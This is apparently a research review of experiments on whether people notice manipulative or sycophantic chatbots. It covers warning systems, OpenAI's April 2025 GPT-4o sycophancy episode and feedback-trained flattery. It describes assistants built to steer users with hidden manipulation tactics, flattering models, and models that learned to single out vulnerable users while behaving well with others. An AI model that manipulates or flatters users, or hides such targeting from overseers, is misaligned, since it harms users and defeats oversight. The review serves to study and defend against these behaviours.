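Suspicion rates from different experiments are hard to compare. Sabour and colleagues found rates of up to 28.9% in their financial scenarios without asking participants about suspicion, while Salvi and colleagues asked directly and found 22.3% for persuasive chat. The higher rate doesn't show that participants in the financial scenarios were more perceptive, because the assistants, the options and the counting methods all differed.

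The best comparison comes from Sabour and colleagues' study, which used the same method for both kinds of scenario. Across the two manipulative assistants, 16 of 76 people voiced suspicion in the financial scenarios and 7 of 78 in the emotional ones. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, but there are several reasons to think it could be real.

One is that people know what a seller wants. Sabour and colleagues point out that consumers expect advertisers to have a commercial motive, whereas few would expect a hidden motive in a chatbot that offers emotional support. It's easy to see who gains if a user buys an overpriced fitness tracker. But in this experiment nobody stood to gain if a user blamed themselves for an argument with a friend, so a participant who looked for a motive in the emotional scenarios would have found nothing plausible.

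Bad financial advice is also easier to check, because the imaginary user had stated a budget and anyone could see that a product cost more. People have no similar figure to show them that venting to a friend is a bad idea. Those who think the advice is poor may attribute that to the chatbot's limited understanding of people, much as Rao and colleagues' readers often explained an AI's odd replies as misunderstandings.

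The tactics also differed between financial and emotional scenarios. The assistant with the list of tactics used false urgency in 3.0% of its financial replies and 0.3% of its emotional ones, and it diverted attention from an option's drawbacks more often in financial replies. In the emotional scenarios, its most common tactic, used in 45.8% of replies, was to associate the harmful option with pleasant feelings. People are used to urgency from salesmen, but they hope for encouragement when they tell someone about a problem.

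Greater suspicion did not make the financial group safer. Compared with the neutral assistant, the manipulative assistants raised the rate of changes for the worse by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of scenario. Most people in the financial scenarios voiced no suspicion, and those who did may have suspected the wrong option or been persuaded anyway.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving an emotional-support chatbot something to sell, such as a paid wellness app. If people became as suspicious of it as they were of the shopping assistants, that would suggest the visible motive matters most. If they still trusted it, the comforting tone would be a more likely explanation.

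## Experiments on flattering chatbots and whether users see the flattery

The chatbots with hidden aims mostly pushed people towards something they hadn't chosen, such as a particular book or a bad way of coping, whereas a sycophantic chatbot backs what they already think or want. Users might recognise that it is agreeing to please them, or they might take the agreement for an honest opinion. Several large randomised experiments are relevant here, although most were designed to measure how flattery affects people and included few questions about whether they recognised it.

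### Advice about personal conflicts

People who ask a chatbot about an argument often want an outsider's view. One user told the New York Times in 2023 that a bot's answers came from "analysis and data, not human emotions" (recounted in The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?*, 2026). In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested what happens when the chatbot takes the user's side.

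Three experiments included 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all four cases. Some participants read a reply that sided with the writer, and the rest read one that agreed with the forum users. One of these experiments also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

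In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight turns. The system prompt told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The agreeable version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the sycophantic replies, in points on scales that ran up to 7.

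| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, supposed author varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

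Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a sycophantic reply from the chatbot, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% after a critical one.

None of these ratings shows whether people realised the chatbot was being too agreeable. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants called both kinds of assistant objective at the same rate, and concludes that they couldn't tell when an assistant was being too agreeable. The figures behind this appear to be in the paper's 2025 preprint, for which an AI judge searched participants' written impressions for any mention of the assistant being fair, neutral or unbiased. It found such a mention in 7% of the impressions of the sycophantic assistant and 8% of those of the critical one.

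That is weak evidence for Stanford's conclusion. More than 90% of participants didn't mention objectivity, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the count misses anyone who had the thought but didn't write it down. In the live chats, neither assistant was objective, since each had instructions to reach a fixed verdict whatever the user had done, so participants were not wrong to rate them equally. Calling either one objective was a mistake, which some participants made when they credited the sycophantic assistant with an "honest assessment" and "helpful guidance free from bias".

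The wording of the replies may have disguised the agreement. According to Stanford, models rarely said outright that a user was right, and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user asked whether it was wrong to have deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship beyond money.

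People who considered the adviser more objective were also more strongly affected by its agreement. They may have accepted the verdict because they thought it came from a neutral judge. But they rated the adviser after reading its verdict, so they may have called it objective because they found the verdict convincing.

### Political arguments

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people, that asked about bias directly. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot was instructed to validate the participant's view, and another's was instructed to question it and introduce other perspectives. A third group's chatbot had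 no special instructions, and a control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Participants preferred the chatbots that agreed with them. Talking to a sycophantic chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to one that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants also viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

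These ratings are better evidence that users were mistaken than the comments on objectivity in Cheng and colleagues' study. The sycophantic chatbot being rated had instructions to take the participant's side, so it would have supported gun control with some participants and opposed it with others. The samples were fairly balanced between Democrats and Republicans, so people with opposite views were probably rating the same chatbot as unbiased.

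However, participants may have understood "bias" to mean a fixed political slant. Someone could think "it's just agreeing with me" and still not call the chatbot biased, because it doesn't favour a party. Asking whether the chatbot would have agreed with anybody would have avoided this problem.

In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, some chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed with the participant. One-sided facts were mainly responsible for making attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation was mainly responsible for people's enjoyment. Users might recognise validation as flattery, but a one-sided selection of facts is harder to spot because each fact can be true.

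These results apply most directly to chatbots instructed to flatter. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models in Rathje and colleagues' study had no effect on people's political attitudes.

### Why agreement looks like accuracy

People expect an accurate source to agree with what they believe, so a chatbot's agreement seems to be evidence that it is accurate, and its disagreement evidence that it isn't. This inference is reasonable if the user's opinion doesn't influence the chatbot's answer. A sycophantic chatbot's answer depends partly on the user's opinion, so its agreement is very little evidence of accuracy.

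A small example with invented figures shows how the mistake happens. Omar is 90% sure that his landlord has to pay for repainting his flat. He tells a chatbot this and asks if he is right. As far as he knows, the chatbot is equally likely to be accurate (right 90% of the time), unreliable (right half the time) or pleasing (certain to agree with him). The question has a yes-or-no answer, so an accurate chatbot will agree with Omar if they are both right or both wrong:

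0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

An unreliable chatbot will agree half the time. The table shows what Omar should believe once he has read the answer.

| Kind of chatbot | Chance that it agrees | Omar's belief beforehand | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 82% | 33% | 35% | 26% |
| Unreliable | 50% | 33% | 22% | 74% |
| Pleasing | 100% | 33% | 43% | 0% |

If the chatbot agrees, Omar should suspect it of just pleasing him slightly more than before. The change is small because he expected an accurate chatbot to agree too. Now suppose he had never considered that a chatbot might just be pleasing him, and thought it equally likely to be accurate or unreliable. Its agreement would then make him more trusting instead of more suspicious, raising his belief that it is accurate from 50% to 62%.

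Disagreement would prove that the chatbot isn't simply pleasing the user, yet it would also make him 74% sure that the chatbot is unreliable. Rathje and colleagues' participants similarly called the disagreeable chatbots highly biased.

Omar doesn't see the flattery because he is confident in his view. Since he is 90% sure, he should consider agreement only 1.2 times as likely from a chatbot that tries to please him as from one that tries to be accurate. If he had been 50% sure, he should have considered it twice as likely. Users who are most convinced of a mistaken view are therefore the least able to notice that a chatbot is humouring them.

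Omar could learn more by asking about several unrelated matters. If he were 90% sure of his view each time, an accurate chatbot would agree with him five times in a row only 37% of the time, while a pleasing one always would. He could learn even more by proposing an idea he knows is bad, as some Reddit users did. An accurate chatbot would endorse it 10% of the time, so a pleasing one would be ten times as likely to agree.

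People have other clues when the flatterer is human. Du and colleagues observe that people usually know the flatterer's position, as when an employee praises a manager, and that bystanders may see the flattery and ridicule it. A chatbot has no obvious position or personal gain, and it usually talks to one person in private.

The example fits the bias ratings, but people may simply like anything that agrees with them and rate it favourably in every respect. The two explanations predict different ratings from users who have no idea whether their view is correct. If people reason as Omar does, these users shouldn't take agreement as a sign of accuracy, but if liking is the cause, they should still rate an agreeable chatbot highly.

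### What users do notice

Users notice when a chatbot validates them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people. They compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one and, in two of the studies, with one that challenged the user. They made the neutral version by having the model write an answer, then removing any remaining validating language in a second step. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, and found that people often read neutral replies as agreement.

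In the longest study, 1,364 people were assigned to one of the three assistants or to no assistant for three weeks. Those with an assistant had up to 12 conversations about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm. At the end, they rated how much their assistant had validated and challenged them. The researchers used these ratings to check whether each version came across as intended, and they report that it did.

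In another of the studies, 391 people each had one conversation with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. The sycophantic one was rated 0.73 standard deviations higher for validating people and recognising their strengths. If each participant had suspected flattery whenever that rating passed a certain threshold, d′ would also be roughly 0.73 on the usual bell-curve assumption, somewhat better than the 0.48 for the bookshop's persuasive chatbot. With the threshold halfway between the two average ratings, 64% of those who talked to the sycophantic assistant would have suspected flattery, compared with 36% of those who talked to the neutral one.

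But feeling validated is different from recognising flattery. To recognise it, a user has to judge whether the chatbot would have agreed anyway, which is harder than seeing that it agreed. The same participants gave the two assistants similar ratings for practical advice and new perspectives, although the researchers had designed only the neutral one to present several perspectives. They seem to have noticed the praise but not the missing perspectives.

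Heavier flattery can also put people off. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as how to invest or how much money to share. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary assistant, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or had no chat. The ordinary assistant tilted towards arguments on the user's side by 29 percentage points, and the more sycophantic one by 59. People found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

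People may have given those lower ratings because they recognized the flattery or because they didn't get enough useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann measured what people thought of the assistant's help, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people thought it was trying to please them.

The participants who liked the ordinary assistant had some reason to, because the information it gave could still improve their decisions even though it was sycophantic. It brought the decisions of people with opposite inclinations closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and it improved accuracy in tasks that had a correct answer. The extra sycophancy made the decisions converge less, but people still ended up no further apart than those who had no chat. Of the 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82% had expected the chats to push people apart.

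People disliked extra sycophancy here but preferred sycophantic replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which used a different comparison. Cheng and colleagues' alternative replies told people they were in the wrong, while Conlon and Schwardmann's were already agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may provide about as much validation as users want.

Plain agreement may be harder to notice than praise. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which a chatbot's agreement increased trust in it when the agreement came without flattery. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, replies that took the user's side affected people's judgment of the dispute about as much in a machine-like tone as in a warm one.

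### Not noticing or not minding

People may also know that a chatbot is flattering them and want the flattery. Somebody who has just argued with a partner may want comfort more than an impartial opinion. Du and colleagues cite studies in which praise from a computer made people feel better and rate the computer more highly, even when they recognised that the praise was insincere. High ratings for a sycophantic assistant therefore don't prove that users failed to notice the flattery.

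The best evidence that users don't mind flattery comes from Ibrahim and colleagues' last study. In it, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with each of the three unlabeled assistants, in random order, then chose one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic assistant. These people were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say theirs gave the most objective advice.

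Many participants who had tried the alternatives still preferred the agreeable assistant, mostly for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. But they explained only why they chose it, so someone who chose it because it was understanding may also have believed that its verdict was fair.

It's also doubtful that most people set out to be flattered. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want when discussing a personal situation. They wanted emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both.

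Rathje and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that users don't notice flattery, because they measured enjoyment and perceived bias separately. A person who noticed the flattery and liked it could report enjoying the chat, but would have no obvious reason to call the chatbot unbiased. The evidence is still uncertain because participants may not have thought of flattery as a kind of bias.

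Cheng and colleagues' trust ratings can't show whether users saw the flattery. Their moral trust scale combines truthfulness and integrity with consideration and goodwill, so a user who knew that the chatbot was just being kind could give it a higher total score without thinking it any more honest. Separate scores for each quality would be more informative.

Users can probably tell when a chatbot is warm and validating, and many of them like it, but they are probably worse at noticing when it has given them only one side of an issue.

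Knowing that chatbots flatter people may not help users much when a chatbot flatters them. Dan Jurafsky, senior author of Cheng and colleagues' paper, told Stanford that users are aware of the flattery but not that it makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, chatting with the assistant affected people who named flattery as a drawback of AI no differently from everyone else. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study trusted a reply less when told that an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but its agreement influenced them just as much. Someone can believe that chatbots flatter people and still think a particular answer is fair because it matches what they were already sure of.

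## Experiments that tell users what the chatbot is after

In most of the experiments so far, people had to work out a chatbot's aim for themselves. Other researchers have told users the chatbot's aim, then checked whether they believed it and whether they treated the chatbot differently as a result.

### One chatbot with three motives

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) took their idea from the placebo effect, in which a sugar pill can help patients who believe in it. They had 310 people talk to a mental-health chatbot for about 30 minutes and decide whether to recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, they told one randomly chosen group that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, a second that it had no motives, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive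 them. Each group used the same two chatbots. About half the people in each talked to one that ran on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and the rest talked to a version of ELIZA.

Afterwards, participants judged the chatbot's motive from their own experience. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the first group believed it was caring and 79% of the second believed it had no motives, but only 44% of the third believed it was manipulative.

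The first two groups were describing the same chatbot, so they can't both have been right. The only difference between them was what the researchers had told them, so users can attribute a goal to a chatbot because of a label rather than anything the chatbot does.

The 44% may be too high. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' supplementary data give average ratings on single questions from people who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative. Allowing for rounding, every one of these averages is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests there were only 16 such people. The same reasoning gives 17 for ELIZA. Even if all 33 were in the group that had heard the warning, they would make up only about a third of it. MIT News suggests that people may try to "see the good" in AI, as they do in each other. But the participants may also have looked for signs of deception and found none.

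The statements affected how people rated the GPT-3 chatbot, but not how far they trusted ELIZA. The ratings here are out of 7.

| What the researchers said | GPT-3: trustworthy | GPT-3: gave effective advice | ELIZA: trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is caring | 5.13 | 4.52 | 1.83 |
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 3.65 | 1.88 |
| It is manipulative | 3.81 | 3.58 | 2.02 |

Participants found ELIZA extremely repetitive and often nonsensical, which probably made any hidden motive hard to believe. GPT-3's answers were good enough to fit more than one account of its motives.

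Users' beliefs may also have changed the conversations. MIT News describes a feedback loop in which users who thought the chatbot was caring wrote more positively, which made its replies more positive, while the opposite happened with users who thought it was manipulative. A suspicious user could therefore make a chatbot's replies more negative and then take them as proof that it was manipulative.

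The evidence for the downward spiral is stronger. Among people who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, the users' and the chatbot's messages became more negative on both measures of tone. Among those who thought it was caring, the chatbot's messages became significantly more positive on only one measure, and the users' messages showed no clear trend. These comparisons group people by what they believed at the end, not by what the researchers had told them, so some may have decided that the chatbot was manipulative because the conversation had gone badly.

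GPT-3 is now very old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. A label might matter more with a current assistant, because its fluent answers fit almost any motive, or it might matter less, because people now have their own experience of chatbots. One of the findings has more recent support. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), people attributed weaker ulterior motives to an AI than to a human even when the researchers had described both as having strong ones. Chen and colleagues' companion video, with its talk of a caring friend, did not make people trust language models more, so describing the models in general may work differently from describing one chatbot.

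### Live warnings about a manipulative assistant

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* gave people much more detailed information, and this time it was true. In the study, 488 Americans asked an assistant for advice on a topic such as managing money. The assistant, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a harmful hidden aim adapted from Shen and colleagues' study, such as steering the user towards risky financial decisions. Before each reply, it chose at most one of 17 manipulation tactics and one of five hidden incentives. It also had instructions to back off if the user resisted.

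A system called DISARM showed warnings to 238 of the participants. After the chatbot's third reply, these users saw a notice that it could be manipulative, along with the kind of pressure it had just used. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users who clicked on the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic and the incentive it might serve.

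Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Without warnings, their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the view the assistant was promoting, compared with 3.3 points with warnings, a reduction of 78%. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their answers.

The warnings also lowered people's opinion of the assistant, again on scales up to 7.

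| Rating | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| It had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| It was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| It was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| Its advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| I plan to act on some of its advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |

People who saw no warnings generally thought that a manipulative assistant meant well. People who saw on-screen warnings about manipulation throughout the conversation were more doubtful, but their average rating for good intentions was still only slightly below the midpoint of 4.

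Few of them confronted the assistant about its motives. The researchers classified all 1,927 messages from the group with warnings, and a message could belong to more than one category:

- 40.5% showed no resistance, for example "Ok thank you, that could be helpful".
- 28.4% disputed what the assistant had said.
- 24.0% tried to change how it was answering, for instance by asking for other options.
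- 7.0% expressed a feeling such as disbelief or discomfort.
- 4.6% challenged its motives.

Someone who accepts that an assistant is manipulative may still see more point in arguing about a paid app than in asking about the assistant's agenda. The people who resisted least tended to move furthest towards the assistant's view. Arguing may not have protected the others, because people who already disagreed would have had more reason to argue.

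After the conversation, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim. The group without warnings then raised its rating of how biased the advice was from 4.30 to 5.28. Telling people afterwards can therefore change their opinion of the advice, as it did for many of Day's users when they saw the chatbot's written goals, but the advice may already have influenced them by then.

### Which warnings change what people do

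Some other warnings have changed people's opinion of a chatbot without making its advice less influential. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Some of them had a banner above the chat that read, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."

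The warning banner lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. But people who saw the banner were about as sure that they were in the right as people who didn't, and they were no more willing to make amends. The banner also didn't make them feel less understood. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept such a warning in general but doubt that it applies to them.

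A more specific disclosure worked better in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign. Without any disclosure, the chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A label saying only that it was AI made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. When the researchers showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive goal, its effect fell to 6.3 points.

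The banner about flattery warned of what the chatbot *may* do, while DISARM's tags and the disclosure of the chatbot's instructions described what the chatbot in use was doing. That difference could explain the results, but so could the subject, since people may find it easier to discount an argument about public policy than a reassuring verdict on their own behaviour. Salvi and colleagues' "Sponsored" label was also specific but had no clear effect on which books people chose.

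A warning can also change what people do without making them more likely to report manipulation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages contained a scripted manipulation, such as describing a worse and more expensive hotel much more warmly than the alternative. In one version, a cartoon dog barked whenever a separate AI model detected manipulation, and a message invited the user to think again.

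The dog reduced the share of manipulative suggestions that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Only 13% of participants with the dog chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those who had no warnings. Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative, but those with the dog flagged just 4.3% of the manipulative messages, about the same as those without it (3.7%). They may have seen no need to flag a message that the dog had already barked at, or they may have become wary of the message without deciding that it was manipulative.

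### Better judgment or more suspicion

Every assistant in the DISARM study was manipulative, so we can't tell whether the warnings improved people's judgment or only made them more suspicious. The experiments with the flattery banner and the disclosed instructions have the same problem, because they also had no honest chatbot for comparison.

In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' experiment, calling the GPT-3 chatbot manipulative lowered users' trust in it, even though every group used the same chatbot. This gives some reason to worry that such warnings might just make people more suspicious in general, a possibility that Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, raised with MIT News.

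The DISARM study found a possible sign of this. Before and after the experiment, participants rated whether AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind. The rating fell from 4.61 to 4.18 in the group with warnings and hardly changed in the other group (4.60 to 4.54), although both groups had learned about the hidden aim before the second rating. Lower trust could be an improvement if people had trusted assistants too much, but one assistant built to manipulate is poor evidence about others.

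Misinformation researchers have studied the same question, with conflicting results. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are online games that teach people to recognise the tricks behind fake news. *How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions?* (2023) found that players didn't get better at telling true news from false, but became more likely to call any item false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports a similar result. But *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that such games and videos made people better at telling true news from false without making them more sceptical overall. Warnings about chatbots might have the same effect, although judging a headline is a different task from judging the aim of a conversation.

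### A design that could tell them apart

To answer the question, an experiment needs both an honest assistant and a manipulative one, with some users warned about each and others given no warning. The following figures are invented.

| Condition | Suspect the manipulative assistant | Suspect the honest assistant | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 30% | 10% | 0.76 |
| Warning that only raises suspicion | 60% | 31% | 0.75 |
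| Warning that improves judgment | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |

Both warnings double the share of people who suspect the manipulative assistant, but they differ in how many people wrongly suspect an honest one. A study without an honest assistant would therefore rate them equally effective. Few people seem to suspect an honest assistant without a warning. Only one of the 79 people who used Sabour and colleagues' neutral assistant voiced any suspicion, so a warning that made people suspicious of everything should be easy to spot.

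Adding an honest assistant to the DISARM study would not be enough, though. DISARM took its tags directly from the manipulative assistant's plans, so an honest assistant would have no tags, and participants could get every answer right just by checking for them. A company selling such a warning system would rarely have access to those plans. When the researchers had an AI model identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human annotators barely more often than chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

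One solution is to use a detector that makes mistakes, like the dog, which barked at about 87% of the scripted manipulations and 23% of the ordinary messages (a d′ of about 1.9). Researchers could then check whether people ignored its false alarms or distrusted every message it barked at. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment had both kinds of message, but their published results give how often people flagged the manipulative ones, not how often they flagged the ordinary ones.

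Another solution is to follow the conversation that has warnings with one that has none. Each person could talk to a second assistant, either honest or manipulative, and then say in their own words what it was trying to do. If the warnings taught them something, they should be better at telling honest assistants from manipulative ones than people who never saw a warning.

The researchers should also have the honest assistant give good advice on a question with a known right answer. Otherwise, they would miss the harm done when a warning leads people to reject good advice. Dividing 488 people evenly between the four combinations of assistant and warning would put 122 in each, more than enough to detect a rise in false alarms from 10% to 31%.

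## What users' errors mean for oversight by ordinary people

People without technical training can have some influence over AI assistants. They can rate answers, compare them with other sources, switch to a competing assistant, report problems, take part in public consultations, or vote for politicians who promise new rules. A mistaken belief about an assistant's aims can weaken any of these checks, but some mistakes do little harm.

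| Check | Belief that weakens it | Mistake that does little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rating an answer | "It agrees with me because I'm right" | "The company planned the flattery" |
| Verifying an answer | "The facts are correct, so nobody is selling me anything" | "It's lying", when it has only made an error |
| Leaving for a rival | "The one that understands me gives the best advice" | "The chatbot is greedy", when the company is |
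| Reporting a problem | "That's just how chatbots talk" | "It got bored with me" |
| Consultation and politics | "It has no slant unless a company adds one" | "It has real desires" |

People can be wrong about the cause of a fault and still do something useful about it. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot got bored can send the conversation to its developer, who needs the transcript more than the user's explanation.

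Other mistakes keep people from seeing the fault at all. A traveller who checks the price and departure time of a sponsored flight will find nothing wrong with them. Competition doesn't help much if people move to whichever assistant flatters them most, and most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic assistant after trying three. Some of Shi and colleagues' interviewees didn't object to odd behaviour because they assumed it was "probably just how the LLM works" or weren't sure that anyone had intended it, though a developer would want to hear about the fault whether or not anyone had intended it.

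A voter who thinks all bias comes from secret instructions might support banning them and consider the problem solved, although models also favour some brands without any instructions. People who trust their chatbot but not its maker may ask for rules about how the company handles their data and overlook what the chatbot recommends.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, users' ratings probably helped make ChatGPT more sycophantic, and users' complaints then helped expose the problem. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

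OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT the previous May and updated it several times since. For each update, OpenAI trained the model on example answers and then with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

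The new version did well on OpenAI's usual tests, but none of the company's pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' favourable response.

The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT was agreeing with them on all kinds of subjects, according to MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine, and wrote, "That's manipulation." Journalists took an interest too, and several contacted the software developer Willison (2025), who wrote about it in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

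Over the weekend, OpenAI monitored how people were using the new version and what they said about it, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said the update had also led the model to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

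The people in the A/B test may have judged the flattery more favorably than the people who complained because they were rating compliments they had just received. Strangers who see a screenshot online have no reason to want the compliment to be true. An A/B test also relies on averages, which can look good even if a small share of the answers are alarming.

OpenAI's evidence supports only a modest claim about how users' ratings contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second account was more specific, but said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy and that memory could make it worse in some cases. Neither account gave figures for how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs-up ratings.

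### How ratings become flattery

The following example shows how the loop can work. The figures are invented.

1. Two hundred people with weak business plans ask an assistant for its opinion. It praises 100 of the plans and criticises the other 100.
2. Everyone rates the answer. Half of the people who got criticism appreciate it, which makes 50 thumbs-up. Of those who got praise, 30 recognise it as flattery and press thumbs-down, while 70 take it for good judgment and press thumbs-up.
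3. The company trains a reward model to predict the ratings. The reward model learns to score praise for a weak plan above criticism.
4. The company trains the assistant to get higher scores, so it praises more weak plans.
5. Users rate the new version, and the company uses those ratings in the next round of training.

The ratings in this example favour praise unless at least half of the people who receive it both recognise it and object to it. Half is a high proportion, given that only about a fifth of the people who used the bookshop's persuasive chatbot reported any bias. People who recognise flattery but enjoy it don't count towards that half, because they may still press thumbs-up.

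Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen replies agreed with users more often on those questions and less often on the rest. The same process can therefore reduce flattery where the scores favour correction.

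Ratings from ordinary users may be especially likely to reward flattery. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions will favour agreement more than independent raters do, because they hold whatever misconception the question contains. If they are right, the problem applies directly to thumbs-up buttons.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures give mixed support to the idea that people favour agreeable answers more when the question is their own. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, the preference for the more agreeable answer grew from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. In Anthropic's collection, where paid raters imagined that they had written the request, it shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9. The Arena visitors therefore favoured agreement more than the paid raters did when the stakes were high, but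 less when they were low. The two collections also differ in many other ways.

### Research on training from user feedback

Researchers had warned about this kind of training before the GPT-4o episode. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. In such a case, 98% of users could correctly report that the assistant had treated them well, and the company would learn nothing from those reports about the other 2%.

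Meta tried a similar method on real users of its chatbot, using a heart emoji instead of a thumbs-up. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. The researchers labeled every other message as having no positive reaction, so a satisfied user who closed the app without leaving a heart counted the same as an annoyed one. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

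Han and colleagues then trained two versions of a model to earn hearts as well as be helpful and safe. In a live test, the version that gave hearts a small weight received 9.7% more of them than a version trained without them, and the version with the larger weight received 28% more. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone.

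Giving hearts too much weight in training could lead a model to end its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Hearts were a good record of what had pleased people, but a company that relied on them alone would have trained its chatbot to refuse too little.

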